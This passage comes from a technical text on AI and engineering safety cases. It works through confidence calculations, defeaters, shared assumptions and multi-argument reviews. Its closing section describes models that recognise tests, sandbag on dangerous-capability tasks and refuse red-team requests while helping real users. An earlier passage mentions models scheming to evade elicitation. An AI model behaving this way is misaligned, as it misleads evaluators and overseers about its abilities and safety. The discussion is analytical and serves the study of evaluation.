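In the other, the model succeeds at the proxy tasks. The evidence has failed, and A offers no support in its place. The developer might reply that the tasks were much easier than building a real weapon, but this is a new argument that needs its own evidence. A reviewer should not record it as the old argument with a slightly doubtful assumption.

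A test can also be void, for example because the developer tested the wrong model. A void test gives no support either, but it isn't evidence that the released model is dangerous.

The top claim may be true even if the model clearly has the ability, because the safeguards may work. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, a false claim lower in the argument makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false, since a bad argument for safety doesn't prove danger. The reviewer can then assess B, but B has to meet the threshold without support from A.

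### An attempt to measure confidence in an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence an AI safety case deserves. They started from a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and expanded the part about new kinds of attack. There, the company promises to detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days, following the three steps described in the previous section.

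The fragment has seven components. Three are judgements of how well the evidence supports each step. Three more are assumptions about that evidence, such as that an emergency shutdown drill was realistic. The last is that the steps follow one another without delay. There are also two defeaters: attackers have often gone unnoticed for weeks, and managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure.

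To show how the calculation works, they gave the components hypothetical probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying all seven, which assumes that they are independent, gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Adding the doubts gives a total of 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. They then worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs a probability of about 99.3%, whichever method is used:

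- multiplying: p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927
- adding doubts: 1 − 7(1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such high figures. Some components are predictions about people, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. Others concern attacks nobody has seen yet, so it is hard to say how well monitoring would detect them. The fragment is also a small part of a full safety case, and 95% may be too low a target for the worst risks.

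The arithmetic makes the result look worse because every extra component lowers the total, so a more thorough case can score below a careless one. The steps are also not fully independent, because the same staff and budget may support all of them. In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their paper saying that they no longer recommend either method for general use, since newer methods take account of how the parts of an argument support the whole. The 99.3% figure is therefore best read as a warning about long chains of necessary steps.

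The study also tested a version of the Delphi method for obtaining the probabilities. In this method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough. Copies whose answers had changed least counted more toward the final figure.

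They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. Its probabilities matched the outcomes better overall than the site's own forecasts did. They then asked the panel how likely eight defeaters in the original template were. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including the possibility that serious attacks would stay undisclosed. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model would scheme to get round the training meant to reveal its abilities. These estimates applied before the developer had done anything to answer the defeaters, and they were not the source of the probabilities in the seven-part fragment.

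Ten repetitions gave similar figures, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. This repeatability is useful to an outside reviewer, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. General forecasting questions are also a weak test of whether the panel understands a safety case.

Barrett and colleagues note that their result applies to a structure in which every component is necessary, and that several diverse arguments for one claim might do better. Whether they do depends on how the arguments combine, which is calculated in the next section, but combining them doesn't make any single argument sufficient. Barrett and colleagues also suggest weakening the claim, for instance from "no unacceptable risk" to a stated maximum probability of a stated loss. A developer could justify more confidence in the weaker claim, but the reviewer would have to check that it is still strong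 enough for the decision.

### How practitioners come to trust a case

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, defence and nuclear power. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Testing whether an argument is sufficient alone requires going through it step by step to see whether each conclusion follows, but only five described doing this.

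One participant's company had already written safety cases for several releases of a product when it first searched for defeaters. It found about 25 new problems, roughly half of which were hard to fix. Other participants complained that the search has no clear end, and that a developer can reword ordinary claims as defeaters to make a case look more thoroughly tested.

Thirteen of the 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Some said that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". They also asked what a result such as 0.82 would mean, and whom to believe if two assessors chose different inputs. The interviewers recruited people they knew professionally, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, the objections suggest that a reviewer applying a 95% threshold can use the figures to find the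 doubts that matter, and report those doubts along with the total.

Experts may disagree even about what makes a good defeater. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two safety experts' ratings of 171 defeaters that a language model had written for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. The experts rated how well each defeater explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The lowest figure is partly due to both experts giving most explanations the top mark, which makes agreement by chance likely. The study doesn't show how often reviewers would disagree about whether a defeater has been answered, because the experts weren't judging that.

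### Language models as reviewers

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four assurance cases, including one for a drug pump and one for self-driving software. The researchers varied the instructions and obtained 960 reviews, which one of them rated from 1 (best) to 5. Detailed instructions improved the reviews considerably. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when it also had a sample review to follow.

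The models found real gaps. For example, DeepSeek-R1 found that the case for the drug pump gave no evidence that the pump would avoid an overdose. But all four models sometimes made up details and missed unsupported claims. Gemini flagged two claims about the pump as lacking evidence, although one of them had it. The models' scores for the same case agreed about as much as would be expected by chance.

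These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the error rates are a poor guide to what a reviewer could expect now. A reviewer can check the defeaters a model suggests but can't tell from its output which ones it missed. It therefore makes sense to use a model to lengthen the list of defeaters, but not to treat its failure to find more as evidence that the list is complete.

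Rohlinger and colleagues automated a narrower task by training a program on the defeaters that their two experts had rated alike. It scored 0.84 on average, where 1 is perfect. Such a program can make ratings more consistent, but it learns what counts as a good defeater from the same experts.

### Mistakes when a case has several arguments

A reviewer who knows about argument B can be too lenient about argument A. The reviewer finds a gap in the ability tests that support A, but approves it anyway, reasoning that the safeguards described in B would probably stop misuse. If a colleague is equally lenient about B, both arguments are approved even though neither is sound. The reviewer can avoid this by writing down a conclusion about A before reading B, or by giving the arguments to different people and telling each that theirs is the only one.

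A reviewer should not count several weak arguments as one strong one. Three arguments that each give 60% confidence might together meet the threshold, depending on what they have in common, but the reviewer should still report that none is sufficient alone.

Sometimes the arguments describe incompatible systems. For argument A, the developer might have tested the model's ability without web access, while the monitoring in argument B works only in the company's app, which gives the model web access. Each argument could look sound on its own, but they can't both describe the product the company will release. Less obviously, a developer might say in A that the model knows too little biology to be dangerous, and in B that a copy of the same model will recognise dangerous biology questions. Recognising a dangerous question may take less knowledge than answering it, but the developer has to show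 this.

Barrett and colleagues' checklist includes checking whether the assumptions of separate safety cases are compatible, and the same check works for arguments within one case. The reviewer writes one description of the system as released, including its version, tools and users, and compares each argument with it. An argument that doesn't fit the description fails, no matter how good its evidence is.

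### When a developer may argue in the alternative

Lawyers often argue in the alternative, claiming that the defendant was not there, but that if he was, he acted in self-defence. A developer may do the same when its arguments differ over something it doesn't know. Nobody can be certain what a model can do, so a developer can reasonably argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, but that if the tests missed it, the safeguards would hold. The reviewer should then test the safeguards argument on the assumption that the model has the ability, because attackers would then have more to gain from breaking the safeguards.

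A developer cannot legitimately argue in the alternative about facts it can look up, such as whether the released model has web access. It should check the fact and withdraw the argument that assumes the wrong answer.

If the facts are unsettled, perhaps because the company has not decided whether to include web access, the company can argue by cases. One argument shows that the model is safe without web access, and the other shows that it is safe with it. This is valid if the two cases cover every possibility, but neither argument is sufficient alone. A reviewer who rejects either one cannot accept the claim until the company rules out the case that argument covered.

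## Calculating the confidence that two arguments give together

Two arguments that each fall short of the acceptance threshold may meet it when combined. The increase in confidence depends mainly on how likely the arguments are to fail together.

### Multiplying the doubts

If either of two alternative arguments is sound, the claim is true. The claim can therefore be false only if both arguments have failed. If the failures are independent, so that one failing makes the other no more or less likely to fail, the probability that both have failed is the product of the two doubts:

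doubt from both = doubt from A × doubt from B

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this calculation to their claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, so the doubts are 5% and 10%. Multiplying the doubts gives 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence.

The rule makes high thresholds look much easier to reach. In the AI safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined, a single argument with seven necessary components needed about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall. With two independent arguments of the same length, each argument would need only 77.6% confidence, and each component about 96.4%.

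However, the rule can count a reviewer's earlier beliefs twice. Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that a model is safe before reading anything, because the developer's previous models were harmless. Either argument alone would raise this to 90%. Multiplying the two 10% doubts gives 1%, or 99% confidence. But one argument raises the odds of safety only from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1, a factor of 2.25. If the two sets of evidence are independent, together they raise the odds to 20.25 to 1, which is 95.3% confidence. To use the product rule correctly, the reviewer has to estimate the probability that each argument fails, leaving out any confidence that comes from elsewhere.

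### Limits when the dependence is unknown

Reviewers often can't tell whether two arguments would fail independently, but they can still calculate limits on the confidence that the two give together, known as Fréchet bounds. The probability that both arguments fail can't be greater than the probability that the stronger one fails, so the combined confidence is at least the confidence from the stronger argument alone. It is at most the sum of the two confidences, or 100% if the sum is larger.

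| Confidence from each argument | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 49% and 49% | 49% | 74% | 98% |

The last row is an example from Bloomfield and Rushby. Confidence stays at 49% if the two arguments are always sound or unsound together, and reaches 98% if they are never both sound. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that wrongly assuming independence can do more damage when the individual arguments are weak. That is true of the confidence figures, but a small difference in confidence can still be a large difference in doubt, proportionally. In the first row, the doubt could be 5% instead of 0.5%, a tenfold difference that could matter a great deal if the claim is about a catastrophe.

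The limits also help a reviewer ask an easier question. Suppose each argument gives 90% confidence and the threshold is 95%. Argument A has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail can be at most 5%, so the case meets the threshold if B would fail in no more than half of the situations in which A fails. In the earlier example, the reviewer who found both arguments fairly good had 98% confidence from the two together, which implies that B would fail in a fifth of the situations in which A fails. A reviewer may be able to say that the fraction is well below half without being able to say what it is.

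### Limited evidence and doubtful assumptions

Bloomfield and Littlewood divide the doubt about an argument into two parts. In their example, a plant's shutdown software might be too unreliable but pass a statistical test by luck, because the test was finite. The test might also have rested on a false assumption, such as that its simulated emergencies resembled real ones.

Let α be the probability that the claim is false even though the software passed and the assumptions are true. Let p be the probability that the assumptions are false. If the reviewer cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are, the doubt is at most

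α(1 − p) + p.

With α and p both at 10%, the total doubt is 9% + 10% = 19%, so one statistical argument gives 81% confidence. A longer test reduces α but does not change p. Even an endless test would leave 10% doubt, so the developer has a reason to add an argument with different assumptions.

Now add a second statistical argument with the same figures. There are four possibilities:

| Which assumptions are true | Doubt about the claim |
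|---|---|
| Both arguments' | α |
| Only the first argument's | α |
| Only the second argument's | α |
| Neither argument's | 100% |

The first row is cautious because it treats two valid tests as no better than one. If r is the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, the total doubt is at most

α(1 − r) + r.

This is the formula for a single argument with r in place of p. The benefit of the second argument therefore depends on how much smaller r is than p. With α and p still at 10%, the results are:

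| Probability that both sets of assumptions are false | Confidence from both arguments |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% (as if independent) | 89.1% |
| 0% | 90% |

Bloomfield and Littlewood first derive this formula by supposing that the two sets of assumptions are never both true. This is impossible if each set is 90% likely to be true, but the cautious first row gives the same formula without that supposition.

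The 90% ceiling also comes from that row. At the other extreme, which they call perhaps unrealistically optimistic, the claim is certain whenever both sets of assumptions are true, and confidence with independent assumptions is 97.2%. An intermediate possibility is that the tests are independent in every respect, including luck. The doubt is then 19% × 19%, or 3.6%, so confidence is 96.4%, the same as the product rule gives.

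If the threshold is 95%, the case fails at 89.1% and passes at 96.4%, so the reviewer has to decide whether the second argument also makes a lucky pass less likely. It probably does if it is based on a separate test with new simulated emergencies, because unreliable software would have to pass both tests by luck. If it is another analysis of the same test results, it does not make a lucky pass less likely, and the lower figure is more appropriate.

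### A test and a proof

The second argument could instead be a mathematical proof that the software contains no faults. If the proof's assumptions are true, the claim is certain, and the statistical argument matters only when they are false. With independent assumptions, each having a 10% probability of being false, the doubt is

α × 90% × 10% + 10% × 10% = 0.9% + 1% = 1.9%.

Confidence is therefore 98.1%, compared with 81% from the test alone and 90% from the proof alone. The product rule gives the same result, since 19% × 10% is 1.9%.

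The result also depends on how independent the two sets of assumptions are. If the probability that both sets are false is 5% instead of 1%, the same model gives a confidence of 94.5%. If the two sets are always false together, the test adds nothing to the proof's 90%.

### When the evidence for one argument fails

Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate all their combined figures for the case where the evidence for both arguments succeeded, meaning that the software passed its tests and the proof was completed. The arguments are alternatives only in the sense that one can still support the claim if the other's assumptions are false. The model does not give the confidence that remains after one argument's evidence has failed.

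In the AI example, argument B can make up for a suspicion that argument A's red team was not inventive enough. But if testers have broken through the safeguards, the reviewer can no longer use the combined figure and has only the confidence from A. That confidence may also have fallen if the same testers got the model to help with making a weapon.

Littlewood and Wright later represented such connections in a network model.

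### The Assurance 2.0 calculation

Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence as the last stage of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and assessing safety cases. The reviewer first estimates confidence in each claim that rests directly on evidence, then works upwards, choosing a formula for each step based on how the supporting claims are related.

The choice of formula can affect the result more than the estimates do. With three supporting claims at 90%, 85% and 80% confidence, multiplying the doubts leaves 0.3% doubt, or 99.7% confidence. If the weaker claims address only doubts that the strongest already removes, the combined confidence is 90%. If the parent claim needs all three and nobody knows how they are related, the guaranteed minimum is 55%.

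Each step can also have a sideclaim, which states the conditions under which the reasoning works. The reviewer multiplies the result of the formula by the confidence in the sideclaim. In the example about unreachable code, the sideclaim is that testing and static analysis are adequately diverse and independent. With 90% confidence in it, the calculation is

90% × 99.5% = 89.55%,

which Bloomfield and Rushby give as 89.5%. They comment that diversity adds little when there is low confidence in the sideclaim.

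But the result is lower than the 95% from testing alone, and slightly lower than the 90% from static analysis. Their own limits give a minimum of 95% for these two arguments together. By this calculation, adding static analysis to the tests reduces confidence unless the reviewer is more than 95.5% sure that the two are independent. A developer who must reach 95% would therefore do better to leave out the static analysis, even though it found no problems.

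The reason is that multiplying by 90% gives no credit at all for the 10% chance that the arguments are not independent. Dependence would remove the extra confidence from combining them, but the tests would still support the claim. If the 95% from testing holds whether or not the arguments are independent, a better calculation is

90% × 99.5% + 10% × 95% = 99.05%.

This is still cautious, because it assumes that static analysis adds nothing in the second case.

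When both arguments depend on the same condition, a reviewer should multiply the confidence they give together by the confidence that the condition holds. For example, if the developer tested and analysed the wrong version of the program, neither argument supports the claim. The reviewer should therefore assess such conditions separately from whether the arguments are independent. If the reviewer were 98% confident that the version was right, and the earlier figures did not already allow for this doubt, the result would be 98% × 99.05%, or about 97.1%.

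The original 89.55% is a valid minimum, so a reviewer who accepts a case because such a figure meets the threshold is not being overconfident. Rejecting a case because such a figure falls below the threshold could be a mistake, since the actual confidence may be higher. If deleting a sound argument seems to raise confidence, the reviewer should question the calculation before questioning the case.

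### Noisy-OR and Dempster–Shafer theory

Other methods separate confidence in the evidence from the strength of its support for the claim. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) use a formula called noisy-OR:

confidence = 1 − (1 − k)(1 − x₁v₁)(1 − x₂v₂)

Here x is the confidence in a piece of evidence and v is how strongly that evidence, if correct, would support the claim. The "leakage", k, is any confidence in the claim that doesn't depend on the evidence. In the example about unreachable code, if v is 100% for both arguments and k is zero, noisy-OR is the same as the product of doubts and gives 99.5%. If the reviewer thinks that even perfect tests would give only 80% confidence, the result falls to 97.6%.

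Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which the difference between x and v matters more. They are 90% confident that engineers ran and recorded a set of tests correctly, but even if the engineers did, the tests alone would give only 17% confidence that an algorithm is correct. A formal proof would establish that the algorithm is correct, but nobody has checked it, so they are only 50% confident in the proof. With no leakage, the formula gives about 58%. Removing all doubt about how the tests were run would add less than one percentage point, whereas raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%, so the reviewer should ask for someone to check the proof.

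Dempster–Shafer theory divides belief into three parts: belief that the claim is true, belief that it is false, and belief not committed to either. Guiochet and colleagues use it with the noisy-OR formula and no leakage. They would also get 99.5% for the claim about unreachable code, but would count the other 0.5% as uncertainty, not as belief that the program contains such code.

Subjective logic, a related method, treats alternative routes to a goal differently from several sources of evidence about one claim. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) combines alternative routes with a form of "or", which gives 99.5% belief here. For independent sources on the same claim, it adds up the evidence. In its usual settings, 95% belief is equivalent to 38 favourable observations and 90% to 18, with none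 against in either case. The total of 56 gives 96.6% belief. Since testing and static analysis address the same claim about the code, 96.6% is arguably the right figure under this method.

Changing the method does not remove the problem of dependence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often violate the assumption of independence, for example when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model. Bloomfield and Rushby also object that methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory try to use a single calculation to judge both whether an argument is sound and how strong it is.

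### Objections to the numbers

Some researchers doubt that reviewers should calculate confidence at all. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) looked for cases in which each of 12 published techniques gave implausible results, and found them for nine. For two of the other three, the publications contained no worked example that they could reproduce, and for the third, the example was a poor basis for variations.

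One of their tests shows how far strong claims can outweigh a weak one. Very bad evidence about one of 21 hazards lowered a technique's score for the overall safety claim only from 0.80 to 0.77. Counting 19 of the well-controlled hazards as a single hazard then lowered the score to 0.08, although neither the system nor the evidence about it had changed. Another technique gave 90% confidence in safety when the reviewer was almost certain that the list of hazards was complete, and still gave 86% when the reviewer had almost no confidence in the list.

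A third technique included a question about whether there was information on the competence of the people who had compiled a record of hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. Because that history is information on their competence, the correct answer was yes, and the technique could rate their work as highly trustworthy.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their earlier check for soundness would rule out a case with an uncontrolled hazard or an untrustworthy list of hazards. They think the objection about how hazards are counted is contrived, because the parts of a real case usually divide naturally and a smaller body of evidence would give less confidence.

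This answers most of the specific examples. But Graydon and Holloway's approach of trying extreme or slightly altered inputs also exposes the problem with the 89.55% figure, which comes from a method that appeared nine years later. Alternative arguments also have a version of the counting problem. Suppose a developer tests shutdown software on 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. The chance of a lucky pass is 1%, but there is a 10% chance that the simulations were unrealistic, so Bloomfield and Littlewood's formula for one argument gives 89.1% confidence. The developer then splits the results in half and presents them as two arguments. Each is weaker, at 81%, as Bloomfield and Rushby would expect, but multiplying the doubts gives 96.4%, which meets a 95% threshold without any new evidence. Both halves used the same simulations, so the extra confidence comes entirely from counting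 the assumption that the simulations were realistic as two separate assumptions.

Finding reliable inputs is a more general difficulty. Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source of data on how strongly each kind of evidence supports each kind of claim, and little evidence that experts' estimates are good enough. People may therefore trust precise results more than they should. Graydon and Holloway put the burden of proof on those who propose a technique, but most proposals offered only an example with a plausible result. The only other evidence was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts, and neither showed that a technique was reliable enough for deciding whether to put a system into service. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system produce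 similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

Bloomfield and Rushby respond that words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, which contributed to the failure. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical estimates of risk although engineers had serious concerns about the seals in its rockets. Hobbs and colleagues avoid depending on exact values by treating them as starting points to vary, and by comparing results as ratios. This is a good defence of using numbers to decide where more evidence would help, but a weaker defence of accepting a case because the total is 96% and not 94%, since that decision depends on the exact values.

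A smaller objection is the extra work, which practitioners described to Diemert and colleagues as one of the barriers. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates that a typical case with about 350 elements would take 14 hours to assess with a noisy-OR method and 26 hours with one based on Dempster–Shafer theory. Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and did not measure how long people took. These judgements account for most of the total, so the real time could be much higher if the evidence needs long discussion.

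Combining two arguments that a reviewer has already assessed takes far less work, because the reviewer only has to estimate how likely they are to fail together. Reviewers are unlikely to have data on this, and two reviewers who agree about each argument separately may still give different answers.

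## Finding what the arguments share

Reviewers rarely have data on how often two arguments fail together, but they can look for reasons why both would fail. One such reason is a shared assumption, which is a claim that two or more arguments depend on, so that all of them are weakened if it is false. Two arguments can share an assumption even if they use quite different methods, and the assumption may be unstated in both.

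### Why different-looking arguments fail together

Shared evidence is usually the easiest link to find. In the running example, the developer might take the proxy tasks in argument A from a red team's list of attack plans and use the same list to test the safeguards in argument B. If the list omits the plan that a real attacker would follow, neither the proxy tasks nor the safeguard tests will cover it.

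If the same people write both arguments, they can make the same mistake in each. They may also base both on the same mistaken view of the system, for example by thinking of the model as something people chat with when customers will let it work alone for days. A separate team can end up with the same view, because it usually learns about the model from the first team's documents.

A shared blind spot is harder to find because nobody has thought of it. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) gives an example from the LEP particle collider near Geneva. For the collider's first five years, nobody considered that electric current leaking from a local railway might affect measurements of a particle's mass. The current ran through the vacuum pipe and altered the collider's magnetic field, so repeating the measurement on the same machine would not have removed the problem.

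Two arguments can also fail together without sharing any particular assumption. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest that discovering one false assumption is a sign that the engineers "do not understand things well" in general. If the engineers' simulated emergencies turned out to be unlike real ones, a reviewer might reasonably doubt that they had written the right specification for a proof.

### A procedure for finding shared assumptions

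The reviewer first lists the assumptions of both arguments side by side, including unstated ones, along with the people, data and tools each argument relies on. Some entries will be the same assumption in different words. For example, "the proxy tasks are representative" and "the simulated attacks are realistic" both depend on the developer knowing how attackers work.

The reviewer then asks of each assumption, "If this were false, what would I think of the other argument?" The table gives possible answers for the running example.

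| Assumption | If false, effect on A (the model lacks the ability) | If false, effect on B (the safeguards would stop misuse) |
|---|---|---|
| The red team is as inventive as real attackers | The proxy tasks may miss the real plans | The simulated attacks may miss the real ones |
| The developer tested the version it will release | No support | No support |
| Training on the proxy tasks brings out the model's full ability | The model may be dangerous | Attackers have more to gain from breaking the safeguards |
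| The company closes suspicious accounts quickly | None | Attackers have more time |

Finally, the reviewer imagines that both arguments have failed and looks for a single fact that would explain both failures. This pre-mortem of the whole case can reveal links that the reviewer missed by going through the list one line at a time.

The answers also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a reviewer puts the doubt about A at 10% and the doubt about B at 2%, and thinks that B would fail in a tenth of the situations in which A fails. The probability of both failing is then 1%, which implies that A would fail in half of the situations in which B fails. If that seems far too high, one of the estimates is wrong.

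If one false assumption would make both arguments fail, the doubt about the top claim can't be lower than the doubt about that assumption, unless something else supports the claim. Suppose each argument has a 10% chance of failing, including a 5% chance that a shared assumption is false, and the arguments otherwise fail independently. The chance that both fail is then about 5.3%, compared with 1% if they shared nothing. The case misses a 95% confidence threshold, and more evidence for the other parts of either argument can't raise confidence above that.

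The developer can collect evidence for the shared assumption or rebuild one argument without it. Bloomfield and Littlewood call the deliberate choice of arguments with different weaknesses "forced diversity", a term from the design of backup systems. In principle, this choice could make the arguments less likely to fail together than if they were independent. But an argument limited to fewer assumptions will usually need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

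### A test and a proof with linked doubts

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out in detail how doubts about assumptions pass from one argument to another. They considered software that has to respond in an emergency, with one argument based on testing and the other on formal verification. The testing argument needs an oracle, which is whatever decides if the software responded correctly to each test.

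Their model is a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts affect which others. It has six variables:

- **S**, the true probability that the software fails when needed, which nobody can observe.
- **Z**, whether the specification correctly describes what the software should do.
- **O**, whether the oracle is correct.
- **T**, whether the tests showed any failures.
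- **V**, whether the verification succeeded.
- **C**, whether the reviewer accepts the claim, which here is that S is below one in 1,000.

Both arguments depend on the software, but the test results also depend on the oracle and the verification on the specification. The specification connects the two arguments as well, because an expert who learned that it was wrong would trust both the software and the oracle less. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

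They then calculated the remaining doubt after 4,602 failure-free tests and a successful verification. The table gives two of their settings. The first two columns of percentages follow from the expert's starting beliefs about the specification and the oracle.

| Setting | Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is right | Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt after verification alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
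|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 62% | 29% | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Second | 12.5% | 50% | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% |

The second argument removes almost two thirds of the doubt in the first setting, but adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth in the second.

The settings differ in other ways too, but the relation between the two errors has a large effect. In the second setting, the oracle is four times as likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong. If the two errors were unrelated and nothing else changed, Littlewood and Wright's formula would give 3.2% doubt after both arguments instead of 6.2%.

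The first setting is more favourable than their description suggests. They describe the association between the errors as positive, but the probabilities they print, which reproduce the published 4.5%, make it negative. In this setting, the oracle is most trustworthy when the specification is wrong, which is when the reviewer needs it most. With a positive association of the same size, the formula gives about 9% doubt. A reviewer therefore shouldn't expect a second argument to remove two thirds of the doubt in an ordinary case, where one misunderstanding could easily cause both errors.

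Littlewood and Wright also found no standard way to combine separate models of the two arguments into one model of both. Someone has to do the additional work of deciding how the arguments' assumptions are connected. If one reviewer assesses the tests and another assesses the proof, both may leave this work undone.

### How a second success can lower confidence

Apparently favourable evidence can reduce confidence. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert is 99.6% confident in the claim before any testing. The software then passes 17,921 tests without a failure, and the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%. Such a long run of successes could mean that the software is reliable or that the test oracle is missing its failures. Here it raises the probability of a faulty oracle from under 1% to 47%. A faulty oracle in turn makes it more likely that the specification is faulty and the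 software therefore unreliable.

A second argument can also lower confidence, even if it would have raised it by itself. The figures below come from another of their examples, with 10,006 tests.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim | Doubt about the specification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.01% | 0.034% |
| Successful verification | 96.59% | 3.9% |
| Tests without a failure | 99.96% | 0.042% |
| Both | 96.71% | 3.7% |

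Adding the successful verification to the successful tests lowers confidence from 99.96% to 96.71%. This happens in four steps:

1. The expert begins almost certain that the specification and the oracle are both right, but thinks that if the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too.
2. The tests find no failures. This makes reliable software much more likely, but it also slightly increases the doubt about the oracle, and with it the doubt about the specification.
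3. The verification succeeds. The expert believed that faultless software was very rare, so a program checked against a correct specification had less than a 1% chance of passing. Against a wrong specification it was certain to pass. The success therefore raises the doubt about the specification from 0.042% to 3.7%.
4. If the specification is wrong, the software is probably unreliable. The oracle is probably wrong as well, so the clean test results no longer count for much.

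Littlewood and Wright emphasise the second step, but the third has a far larger effect in their figures. Verification alone still helps because it almost rules out faults if the specification is right, which removes most of the original 20% doubt. The tests remove that doubt too, so verification then adds little except a new reason to distrust the specification.

Littlewood and Wright warn that they haven't shown whether this happens when real experts assess real systems. They think that some of the beliefs in the example are unrealistic, such as the near certainty that the specification is right, and that their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They couldn't find a case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. If the claim is that the software never fails, successful tests can't lower confidence in their model, because perfect software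 always passes.

Less extreme beliefs can produce a smaller version of the effect. If, in the second setting of the earlier comparison, the oracle is wrong exactly when the specification is wrong, and each is still wrong 20% of the time, the formula gives 8.8% doubt after testing alone and 10.4% after both arguments. Littlewood and Wright suggest that such a strong association may be implausible, but a developer who generated the oracle automatically from the specification would come close to it.

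A reviewer can ask whether each successful check would still have succeeded if a shared assumption were false. Suppose a red team reports that it found no way to misuse the model. The safeguards may be good, or the team may be poor at finding weaknesses. The developer can help distinguish these explanations by giving the team a model with a known weakness and seeing whether they find it.

### Agreement among physicists

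In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) examined historical measurements and recommended values and found that physicists consistently underestimated their errors. This happened even though many laboratories had measured the same constants by many methods, which might be expected to reveal errors quickly. Bloomfield and Littlewood, who work on computer-based systems, find this chastening because few people in their field would claim to understand it as well as physicists understand physics.

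Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, one of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples, was off by three times its stated standard deviation because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Any other experiment that used the same value would have had the same problem, even if a different team had carried it out carefully.

Measurements of the speed of light are a closer parallel to a case with several arguments. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) recounts that the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements in 1942 and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The later accepted value was 299,792.5. Six investigators using four methods had produced eight results, which were all too low by a similar amount and agreed with each other about twice as well as their stated errors implied.

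Birge later suggested a reason. An experimenter whose first results are far from the accepted value looks for errors and corrects them until the result is close to that value, and "then he stops!" The experimenters used different methods but expected the same answer. Reviewers can do the same if they spend weeks examining a surprising result but accept an expected one in an afternoon.

Bailey later checked stated errors on a much larger scale, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If the stated errors were accurate and followed a bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than three standard uncertainties about 0.3% of the time. For physical constants, the figure was 14%. It was 23% in studies where several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected value or each other's results, so shared expectations can't be the whole explanation. Scientists also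 underestimate the errors in their own work, and a reviewer may have too little doubt about each separate argument for the same reason.

### AI models that recognise tests

Developers of AI models often assume that a model behaves in tests as it would in use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) point out in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that tests of ability and tests of safety both depend on this assumption. A model that recognises a test can therefore weaken the evidence about both what it can do and what it is disposed to do.

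In the running example, a model might recognise the proxy tasks as a test for dangerous abilities and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Argument A would then look stronger than it is. The same model might refuse the red team's requests but help a real user who asked for the same thing, which would make Argument B look stronger than it is as well. The monitoring and account closures in B would be less affected if they work without the model's cooperation.

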